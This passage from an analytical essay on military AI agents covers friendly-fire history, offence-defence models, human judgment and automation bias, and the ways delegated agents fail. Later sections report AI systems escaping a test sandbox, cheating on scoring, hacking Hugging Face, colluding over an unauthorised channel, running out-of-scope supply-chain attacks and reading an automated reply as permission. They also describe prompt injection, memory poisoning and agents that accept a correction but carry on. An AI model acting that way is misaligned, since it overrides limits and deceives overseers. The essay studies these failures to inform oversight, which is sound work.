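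The shootdowns had several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly, as it had in earlier exercises. Patriot units also received too little information from other radars. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery that shot down the Tornado didn't have its communications equipment, which was still in transit. The Army had also trained crews to trust the software, and such training makes automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) hard to avoid.

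Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, adds in *Patriot Wars* that part of the trouble came from the system's design. An engineer told him that the logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything on the right course would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot used the same logic lower down, in airspace full of friendly planes, and gave its crew few chances to influence its decisions.

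The Navy jet was shot down even though commanders had added a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado. They had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot, but they left the engagement software on automatic. When radar interference produced the track of a missile that didn't exist, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Only the standby setting had been preventing the software from firing, so the first available launcher fired. A person was technically in the loop, but he didn't know, or had forgotten, that his order would release a missile.

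Each part of the argument for delegating defence therefore holds only under certain conditions. Operators did have little time to respond to missiles, and the panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would need largely automatic operation. But a system designed for such attacks was poorly suited to a campaign with nine engagements in a month. The defended area was known, but its commanders hadn't kept friendly aircraft out of it, and those aircraft had crews aboard. The panel recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft.

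Friendly fire is still a problem. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, whose crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026), written days later, said that most observers suspected a Patriot, while anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. The incident is evidence about automation only if investigators establish that automated fire caused it.

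Small interceptors over a base are better candidates for delegation, as long as crewed aircraft stay away and the software engages only objects of a certain size and speed. A mistake then usually destroys a cheap interceptor and perhaps somebody's camera drone, although debris can still hurt people on the ground.

### When agents favour the attacker or the defender

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing one. Political scientists first used the concept for land war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

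Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change merely because both sides spend more. A wall along half a border achieves little, since an invader can go around it. If both sides double their spending and the wall then covers the whole border, the defender gains far more than the attacker.

They apply the idea to zero days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker's expected number of zero days is

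S = A × (N − D)/N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so better tools help the attacker. Later, when the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the last few matter most. If the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker must find ten to expect one zero day. If the defender has found 99, the attacker must find all 100. A 10% increase in the defender's effort therefore forces a tenfold increase in the attacker's.

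Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add. It also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, which Glasswing's results contradict. Suppose each side finds 80 of the 100 flaws, but the defender has repaired only 14% of those it found, the proportion of serious open-source flaws that maintainers had fixed by 22 May. The attacker can then use about 71 flaws instead of 16. The 14% figure was an early count, but it shows why better search tools can help attackers for longer than the table implies.

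Even if defenders repair flaws faster, they can be exposed for longer if attackers speed up more. In a hypothetical case, attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and system owners need 45 days to install the repair, so the systems are exposed for 15 days. If AI agents cut the attackers' time to one day and the owners' time to 30, the exposure grows to 29 days.

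The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Defenders have done best where the same organisation finds and repairs the flaws, as Mozilla did. Anthropic says that companies patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, in the first three weeks of a separate security product. Attackers have also gained, and models have completed simulated attacks on undefended networks. In May, Google reported what it believed was the first zero-day attack tool that criminals or spies had developed with AI help, according to an opinion piece, Blaze Media's *A secret bot army is phishing, scamming, and sabotaging our lives*. The head of the US Air Force's cyber command, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, said in August that agents cut the time for reconnaissance and writing attack code from months or years to minutes and seconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*,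 but he gave no measurements in the published remarks.

Who gains also depends on how similar the two sides' models are and whether defenders invest. Similar models may find the same flaws, which helps a defender who repairs them promptly. Garrity found 18 Glasswing flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers do sometimes find the same flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the long-run advantage for defence assumes organisations will invest in it. A software company with its own security team may reach the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table while an army's old supply network is still near the middle.

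*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether declaring an overall winner is useful, because "balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the damage done or the effort required, and because policy should favour defence whichever side is ahead. Armed forces still have to decide where to spend their money, and the answer differs between software and missiles.

For missiles, more spending on both sides tends to favour the attacker. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, an average of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 out of ten missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, nine get through. To keep the average below one, the defender would need four interceptors per missile, or 400 in total, which is twenty times as many interceptors for ten times as many missiles.

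Faster software can save some of those interceptors. If the defender has time to fire one interceptor at each of ten missiles, see which survive and fire again only at those, it uses about 13 instead of 20 for the same protection. The saving depends on quick tracking and assessment, which don't require a language model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence might eventually do better against drone swarms. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers one after another, so a large enough group might fill the air around a target. They call this plausible but far from certain. The defending drones would also have to tell attackers from their own drones at very close range, thousands of times in a single raid.

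## Human judgment over actions that have been delegated

No person could check thousands of such distinctions during a raid, so a commander who relies on defending drones has to trust them once they are in the air. For strikes on people and buildings, armed forces promise that a person will decide, as the Department of War does for Agent Network. How much human judgment that promise preserves depends on what else is left to the person besides the decision.

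### Deciding, understanding and refusing

If an agent's proposals take effect only when a person approves them, that person keeps the formal decision. To decide well, they must also understand the case. They also need to be able to refuse in practice, which means having enough time to do so and facing only consequences they can bear.

Suppose an agent recommends a strike on a warehouse. It reports that armed men unloaded crates there on two nights and that nobody lives within 150 metres. The duty officer reads the summary, looks at the two attached photographs and approves the strike. But the agent chose its evidence from 40 hours of drone video, which also shows people queuing at the back door for flour on both mornings. It left out the queue because it was searching for signs of military use. The officer formally made the decision, but without knowing that people came to the warehouse for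 food.

Now suppose a colleague happens to mention the queue. The aircraft overhead has four minutes of fuel left, no second drone is free to take another look, and a general who wants 80 strikes a day expects a written explanation for every refusal. This officer understands the case but has little practical power to refuse. In both versions, the log records that a human authorised the strike.

Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, asks in its essay *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* whether control is meaningful if a supervisor cannot intervene in real time, or if an operator approves the output of a network whose reasoning nobody can follow. Operators can also lose meaningful control when they have to decide too quickly. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who receives a rapid list of targets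 from an accompanying drone and, with no time to use the information on the screen, overlooks a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat.

### Davidovic's argument

In her April 2026 paper on the kill chain, Davidovic argues that for some agents this loss of understanding is built in. Her argument starts from four features that make language-model agents useful for data fusion and battle management:

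| Feature | What the agent does | What a person used to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends another sensor, or decides it has enough evidence | Whether to look again before calling something a target |
| Interpretation | Reconciles a drone's count of four vehicles with a patrol's "small convoy" | What the disagreement between reports means |
| Sub-goals | Breaks "maintain air superiority" into tasks and reorders them as radar tracks appear | What the commander's order requires now |
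| Memory | Raises a threat rating because a similar pattern once came before an ambush | Which past experience is relevant |

Her next premise is that staffs exercised their judgment through these acts. When an agent takes over the acts, it also takes over what she calls normative and epistemic authority, meaning the power to make morally important choices and the duty to form sound beliefs before making them.

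Davidovic then asks what human judgment is for. Diplomats and scholars who insist on it disagree about the reason. Some want safer weapons or a person to hold responsible, while others care about human dignity or stable institutions. Davidovic proposes that all of these purposes require, at a minimum, that a person's judgment help explain the outcome. She argues that the commander's intent and the data about possible targets mostly explain why one target was hit and not another. If an agent interprets the intent and selects the data, a person's approval at the end explains very little.

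The strike on the school at Minab supports her point about data, since the old database entry explains the strike far better than the approval does. But people made that entry and failed to correct it, so human judgment doesn't guarantee a good result even in the right part of the kill chain.

One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent, and that international talks already count this as a form of control. She accepts that people needn't decide every step. But an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plan as its memory grows may do things that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain.

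Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. She grants that real oversight would satisfy some of those who demand human judgment, but she expects that people will need another AI tool to follow the agent. If so, they will be judging whether the agents perform as expected rather than whether a building is a lawful target, and the two jobs need different training.

The last objection is that a military officer still chooses the target, and Davidovic answers it with a comparison. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. Anyone asking why an innocent person was charged would look to the police officer's selection of evidence, even though the prosecutor brought the charge.

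One objection to the comparison is that commanders have always decided from material that somebody else selected, so if selection by others removes judgment from a decision, commanders exercised little judgment before agents arrived. But a human analyst's judgment explains the old kind of selection, and the commander can ask the analyst about it. No person's judgment explains an agent's selection in the same way. This answer is strong when the reviewer sees only a summary, but weaker when the reviewer can open all 40 hours of video and has time to watch the mornings. Its strength therefore depends partly on access and workload, which an armed force can change.

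Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* rules out only some uses, chiefly agents that fuse data or manage the battle where the result may be lethal. She thinks human control can still reduce the danger from object-recognition software that helps choose targets for one-way attack drones. Software used just before a strike may therefore be easier to supervise than an agent that works several steps earlier, because a person can check whether the picture shows a tank.

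She rejects a ban on this subset as unrealistic, since armed forces are already investing in such agents and other industries use them widely. She proposes four steps instead:

- Stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard in places where it can't be effective.
- Develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together.
- Require stronger oversight, including some controls that no language model interprets.
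- Limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome, according to why people wanted it there.

An ordinary program could supply the kind of control she has in mind by refusing to forward any target without two recent images, and the agent couldn't persuade it to make an exception. Her first step, calling it "window-dressing" when an officer signs off without understanding, is riskier. Even an ill-informed officer occasionally notices something wrong, and a headquarters that stopped valuing the sign-off might drop it before a better control was ready.

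### The comparison with mission command

US officers learn to lead by mission command. The commander explains the purpose of an operation and its limits, and subordinates work out the method, even when they can't reach the commander. Since a lieutenant may decide how to capture a bridge, it isn't obvious why an AI agent shouldn't be allowed to choose its own method for a task such as surveillance.

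In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that armed forces should treat agents as subordinates. He wants the Pentagon to put them under commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that units control. As a hobby, he runs dozens of agents on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in his Maryland basement, where they search day and night for underpriced AI hardware. This is some evidence that agents can pursue an intent unattended, though the worst result in this case is probably a bad purchase.

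Mission command works between people partly because a captain and a lieutenant have trained on the same doctrine, so a short order carries a lot of meaning. An agent can read the same manuals, but it may fail at easy tasks even when it can do hard ones. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In all six attempts, Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, yet it twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A lieutenant who can plan a river crossing can surely read a map, but a commander would have to test an agent on both. Nichols accepts this and recommends certifying agents task by task.

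Trust also takes time. Agents have an advantage, because a year of good work by one copy is evidence about every identical copy. But the copies soon diverge, since a supplier may replace the model and each agent's memory fills with different experiences. Davidovic points out that an agent may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer, who then can't tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. Nichols would build trust by observing how agents perform when cut off from their commanders. Someone would have to reconstruct the agents' actions afterwards, and a record of successes wouldn't show how many were due to luck.

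Nichols acknowledges that an agent, unlike a person the army puts in a position, isn't answerable for that position, so he concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk. Annett and Giordano call an agent that exceeds its commander's intent "insubordination by algorithm". They add that a record of the data the agent weighed is necessary but can't justify the use of force, because justification requires weighing principles and imagining what others will suffer. Apart from the question of legal blame, an agent's lack of accountability matters for mission command mainly because fear of blame can't make the agent careful.

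Finally, good subordinates question orders, and an agent can also stop and ask, as the fuel agent described earlier does when it can't meet the officer's conditions. But Davidovic observes that even if developers write fixed rules for when to consult a person, a language model has to interpret them. Agents may also stop at the wrong moment and without considering the order, as when a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in MA-Bench.

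So the comparison gives commanders a reason to let an agent choose how to carry out an order only when they could accept responsibility for any method it might choose. Many fuel deliveries would meet that condition, but an order to find and rank people to kill would meet it only if someone rechecked the evidence for each name.

### Do people defer to machines?

Such rechecking is of little use if reviewers accept whatever the software recommends. Researchers have tested for this automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. The results vary widely with the task.

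Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice was attributed to an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to trust AI but too little to see its limits. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they aren't error rates.

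In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times out of 516 (3.9%), and the public 143 times out of 1,592 (9.0%). In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

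This is encouraging, but the cadets' training may not be the reason. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, about what they would have got by guessing. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but the groups may differ in other ways too.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The researchers count 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers caution that their measure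 can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it will lead officers to trust a bad system if a supplier exaggerates its testing.

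In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with two colleagues. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

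These results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve anything a computer proposes, but they don't show that the soldiers approved the right strikes. A reviewer who rejects more of the software's proposals may be rejecting good ones, and extra detail that makes approval more likely helps only if the recommendation was sound. When the software is an AI agent, it may also write that detail itself.

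The findings also seem to conflict with reports that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think it likely that accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the decisive judgment when they set that level, before any reviewer saw a name. An organisation can produce the effects of automation bias by ordering staff to trust the software more than they should, even if no individual is biased.

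A smaller experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found far more deference. The researchers showed 135 people a series of aerial images, each for 0.65 seconds and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The researchers wanted to create uncertainty about a grave choice, not to imitate military procedure.

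Participants' ability to check for themselves may explain much of the difference. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the shape on the screen with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that software labelling objects on a screen had no significant effect, good or bad, in shoot-or-don't-shoot simulations for the Australian Army. The scenes were simple, and participants trusted their own eyes. The studies differ in too many ways to prove the point, but an officer who reads an agent's summary of 40 hours of video is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

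People's own accounts are weaker evidence, because people may not notice when they defer to an AI. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

The West Point test also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Minab may have involved this kind of error, since some staff expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence.

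### How much time a reviewer has

Participants in the aircraft test judged ten cases, and Holbrook's participants judged twelve. A headquarters using AI agents may face hundreds of cases a day. To illustrate the change, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day.

Take four reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift without a break. Together they have 2,880 minutes a day. Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes and always finds a mistake, that 2% of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers choose at random which ones to check properly:

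| Recommendations a day | Time for each if shared equally | Share that can get a 30-minute check | Wrong recommendations a day | Wrong ones left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 minutes | All | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 14 minutes | 48% | 4 | About 2 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 minutes | 10% | 20 | About 18 |

The agent's accuracy and the reviewers' diligence are the same in every row. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers still make every formal decision but can understand only a tenth of the cases. Checking them all would take 42 reviewers. The headquarters could instead limit the agent to 96 recommendations a day, but it would lose most of the speed it bought the agent for. It could also have a second agent pick out the doubtful cases for people to check. That would help if the second agent were good at spotting them, but it would then decide which cases receive human judgment.

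Even if the recommendations were perfect, commanders would find it harder to refuse them. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and Shereshevsky notes that armed forces pass over many such targets, sometimes out of restraint and sometimes because they lack the capacity to attack them all. With 50 new targets every day, a commander has to deliberately reject targets that a shortage of analysts would once have ruled out. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany expect destruction to rise towards the legal limit as a result. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and says nobody yet knows whether armies without such software would destroy less.

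### When an agent might improve the decision

The comparison so far has been between agents and alert, well-informed people, who are rare in war. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew were under extreme stress and, according to Kahn and colleagues, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. If the crew had relied more on the system, everyone aboard the airliner might have survived.

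An agent doesn't get tired or frightened, and commanders can ask it to look for reasons to hold fire. The agent in the warehouse example missed the flour queue because it was looking for weapons. If commanders had told it to search the same 40 hours for civilians, it might have found people an exhausted analyst would miss. An agent that drafts dozens of plans can also give a commander more ways to avoid harming civilians, such as waiting until a convoy has left a town.

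*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in International Security, argues more generally that AI makes human judgment more important in war. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment. But judgment can still be in short supply, as the four reviewers would find. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a longer-term worry that soldiers who rely on such systems will lose moral skills through lack of practice. They would then be less able to overrule an agent when it was wrong.

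The Australian simulations didn't show the hoped-for improvement, but the scenes were clear, so software had little to add. A fairer test would have both rested and sleep-deprived officers judge cases with known answers, with and without an agent that is sometimes wrong. Some cases would include civilians who are hard to see. The results would support using agents if tired officers with an agent proposed fewer wrongful strikes than tired officers alone, and still caught a fair share of the agent's mistakes. To test whether agents give commanders more options, researchers could count how often commanders choose a plan that only the agent had proposed, and have independent judges rate the likely harm to civilians.

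The comparison with rested officers matters because officers may search less once they have help. Suppose a tired officer misses 30% of hidden civilians and an agent misses 10%. If the officer keeps searching as hard as before and the two make unrelated mistakes, together they miss only 3%. If the officer stops searching and relies on the agent, they miss 10%. A rested officer working alone who missed 8% would do better than that, so a headquarters with these results should fix its shift rota first.

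## How delegated agents go wrong and what testing can show

Officers will catch more of an agent's mistakes if they know what to look for. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways commanders can lose control of a military agent. It derives them from agents' abilities, such as replanning and remembering, and cites no accidents in the field. Preventing a failure also requires knowing its cause, and five causes cover most cases: the agent misreads an order, exceeds its limits while pursuing its goal, falls for an enemy's deception, passes an error to another agent, or changes gradually while in service.

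### Five causes of failure

An agent can misread an order. For example, a commander might tell an agent not to fire artillery on a road until the engineers are clear. The engineers radio that the road is clear of mines, and the agent sends the order to fire while they are still standing on it. Sahoo calls this interpretive divergence, and adds that an enemy can cause it without altering the order, by planting reports that change what the order seems to mean.

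An agent can also understand its limits and still cross them. Suppose it has orders to find an enemy jammer without sending drones over a river. It can't locate the jammer from its own bank, so it sends a drone across. When the commander orders all five drones back, the agent acknowledges the order, recalls one and gives the other four a new route over the same area. Sahoo calls this correction absorption, in which the agent formally accepts a correction but carries on much as before. A related failure, commitment irreversibility, builds up from small steps. The agent may have authority to move a drone, switch on its radar and send a position to the artillery, but by the time it has done all three, the enemy knows an attack is coming and the commander can't easily call it off.

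Enemies can deceive an agent in several ways. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line in a captured document telling it to record a bridge as destroyed. They can poison its memory by feeding it false reports for weeks, until it stores the conclusion that a military convoy is civilian. They can also use decoys such as inflatable missile launchers, which have long fooled people, and identical agents may all fall for the same one. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers from a US government centre combined ordinary software flaws with an agent-hijacking attack to take control of ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that operates a computer for its user. They succeeded in about half of their attempts. Even after an operator discovers a deception and tells the agent the truth, an agent that has gathered plenty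 of false evidence may give the correction little weight, which Sahoo calls belief resistance.

Errors can grow as agents pass them on. One agent reports a "possible launcher", a second shortens this to "launcher" in its summary, and a third puts the launcher on a list of targets. Nobody has confirmed the sighting, but Richard and colleagues point out that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. Sahoo describes a more dramatic version called cascade severance, which begins when an enemy tampers with one drone in a group and it behaves oddly. Its neighbours become more resistant to instructions as a precaution, which makes them look odd to the rest, until the operator loses control of the whole group even though each drone reacted sensibly to what it detected.

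The last cause is gradual change in an agent's behavior. For example, an agent watching a border might learn over six weeks that goats cause most alarms at one crossing, and stop sending a drone there. Its orders and software have not changed, and the operator still assumes that a drone checks every alarm. Sahoo calls this mismatch state divergence. It makes later corrections unreliable because the operator bases them on an outdated understanding of what the agent does.

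### How small errors add up

Agents take many steps, so even rare errors matter. If every step has to succeed, each succeeds with probability r, and failures are independent of one another, the chance of completing n steps is

P = rⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 95% reliability per step, it completes only 36% of these tasks. To complete 99% of them, it can fail at no more than about one step in 2,000.

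Checks help a great deal. The fuel agent described earlier proposed crossing a ford that couldn't bear its tankers, but the mistake was caught by checking the map. If checks like that catch and correct nine errors in ten, an agent that would get 95% of its steps right gets 99.5% right, and it completes 90% of its 20-step tasks instead of 36%.

The formula is weak because it assumes that steps fail independently. Richard and colleagues stress that each of an agent's steps shapes the next. If the agent mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher at step three, it may carry out the remaining 17 steps perfectly and still produce a plan for striking the wrong vehicle. Failures can also cluster. If 5% of all steps fail, but every failure falls in the same 5% of missions, perhaps those with bad map data, the agent completes 95% of its missions. A supplier who quotes only the average reliability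 of a step has therefore told the buyer very little about how often missions succeed.

### What agents did under test in 2026

The best-known story of an agent turning on its own side describes a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator kept vetoing strikes, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force said it had run no such test.

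In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The test contained 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents rarely gave up on a problem, even one that looked impossible. They set up an unauthorised message board to help one another, and 93% of the problems they discussed there were among those 198.

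Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer. It didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised. One paused over this concern, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

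OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. At least two of the five causes combined here, since the agents exceeded their limits and passed bad goals to one another. Training had also strengthened their tendency to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw an agent use the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them with the intrusion until 20 July. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis,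 but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured this kind of behaviour in simulation, testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The Institute switched off the filters that normally block such activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task, planting malicious code in software that others use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rate at 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.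 Astra still occasionally carried out these attacks after the Institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. A military headquarters that counts requests for permission as evidence of control should find out which replies its agents accept as approval.

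The Institute's (AISI's) main reservation is that Astra may have acted differently because it realised it was in a simulation. But agents have also attacked real targets during the Institute's tests. In ten of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, which the Institute ran with several models, an agent took unauthorised action against people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The Institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

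### What carries over to military agents

The percentages don't apply to agents with different tasks and tools. All these agents had hacking tasks, some possibly unsolvable, and they had the skill and tools to break into other systems. A fuel-planning agent that can only query a stock database and fill in a form has far fewer ways to misbehave. The image-tracking software on Ukrainian drones has no language model and doesn't plan, so we can't infer anything about it from these incidents.

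The Institute tested without the filters that come with the product on sale, so its results exaggerate the danger for an ordinary customer. But an army that wants an agent to attack networks can't use a model that refuses to attack, so the Institute's set-up is closer to what Army Cyber Command would need for ECHOTRIBBLE than to anything a civilian would use. Armed forces also set tasks that may be impossible, such as finding a launcher that has already left.

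Two findings seem likely to apply widely. First, an agent can recognise that an action is out of bounds and take it anyway, so a written limit shouldn't be treated as an enforced one. Second, the people responsible for an agent may be slow to discover what it has done. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning and still needed nine days to connect them with the intrusion. The Army has asked for an agent that reports back as little as possible, which could make such discoveries slower.

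### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in service

The Department of War promised rigorous testing when it launched Agent Network. Whether tests can justify trust in such a system depends on what engineers call an assurance case. This consists of a claim that the system is fit for use, the evidence testers observed, and an argument for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues examined the third part in August 2026 and concluded that the main difficulty with agents lies in this argument.

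They went through 26 public documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. For each, they asked what it takes for granted about the thing under test. They found eight assumptions, and they argue that agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It makes up actions as it goes |
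| They can specify its inputs in advance | It chooses what to read |
| It connects to a fixed set of systems | New tools and partner agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
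| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Its parts exchange free text written on the spot |
| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast, and too obscurely, to follow |

The first assumption can fail when, for example, an agent proposes moving two units: a maintenance team and the unit screening the main attack, which is due in an hour. Both proposals are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one from that class might check the maintenance team's move and miss the mistake that leaves the attack exposed.

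Richard and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning from how agents work, supplemented by about a dozen interviews. They ran no experiments. Classified programmes may test agents better than the public documents suggest. The researchers also mention supervision but do not assess it, because that would require studies of human operators.

Recent tests show how easily a result can fail to reflect real-world conditions. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. But a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). No security staff were on duty, and the Institute had switched off one of the usual protections for technical reasons. The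 result is still impressive because the models solved everything that remained, but it doesn't show that they could do the same to a company with an alert security team.

*AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) tests invented plans against an invented opponent. During development, the researchers found that changing a scenario's framing had no effect on the plans because the software never passed the framing on. A tester who missed this would have reported that the planner was robust to different framings. The results also depended on the strength of the opponent. Plans won 90% of simulated contests when the opponent made a single random reply, and 82% when it could choose the best of eight.

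### A map of ships

Richard and colleagues illustrate their argument with fictional scenarios, including the naval agent described earlier, which keeps a shared map for a group of warships and chooses which sources to query.

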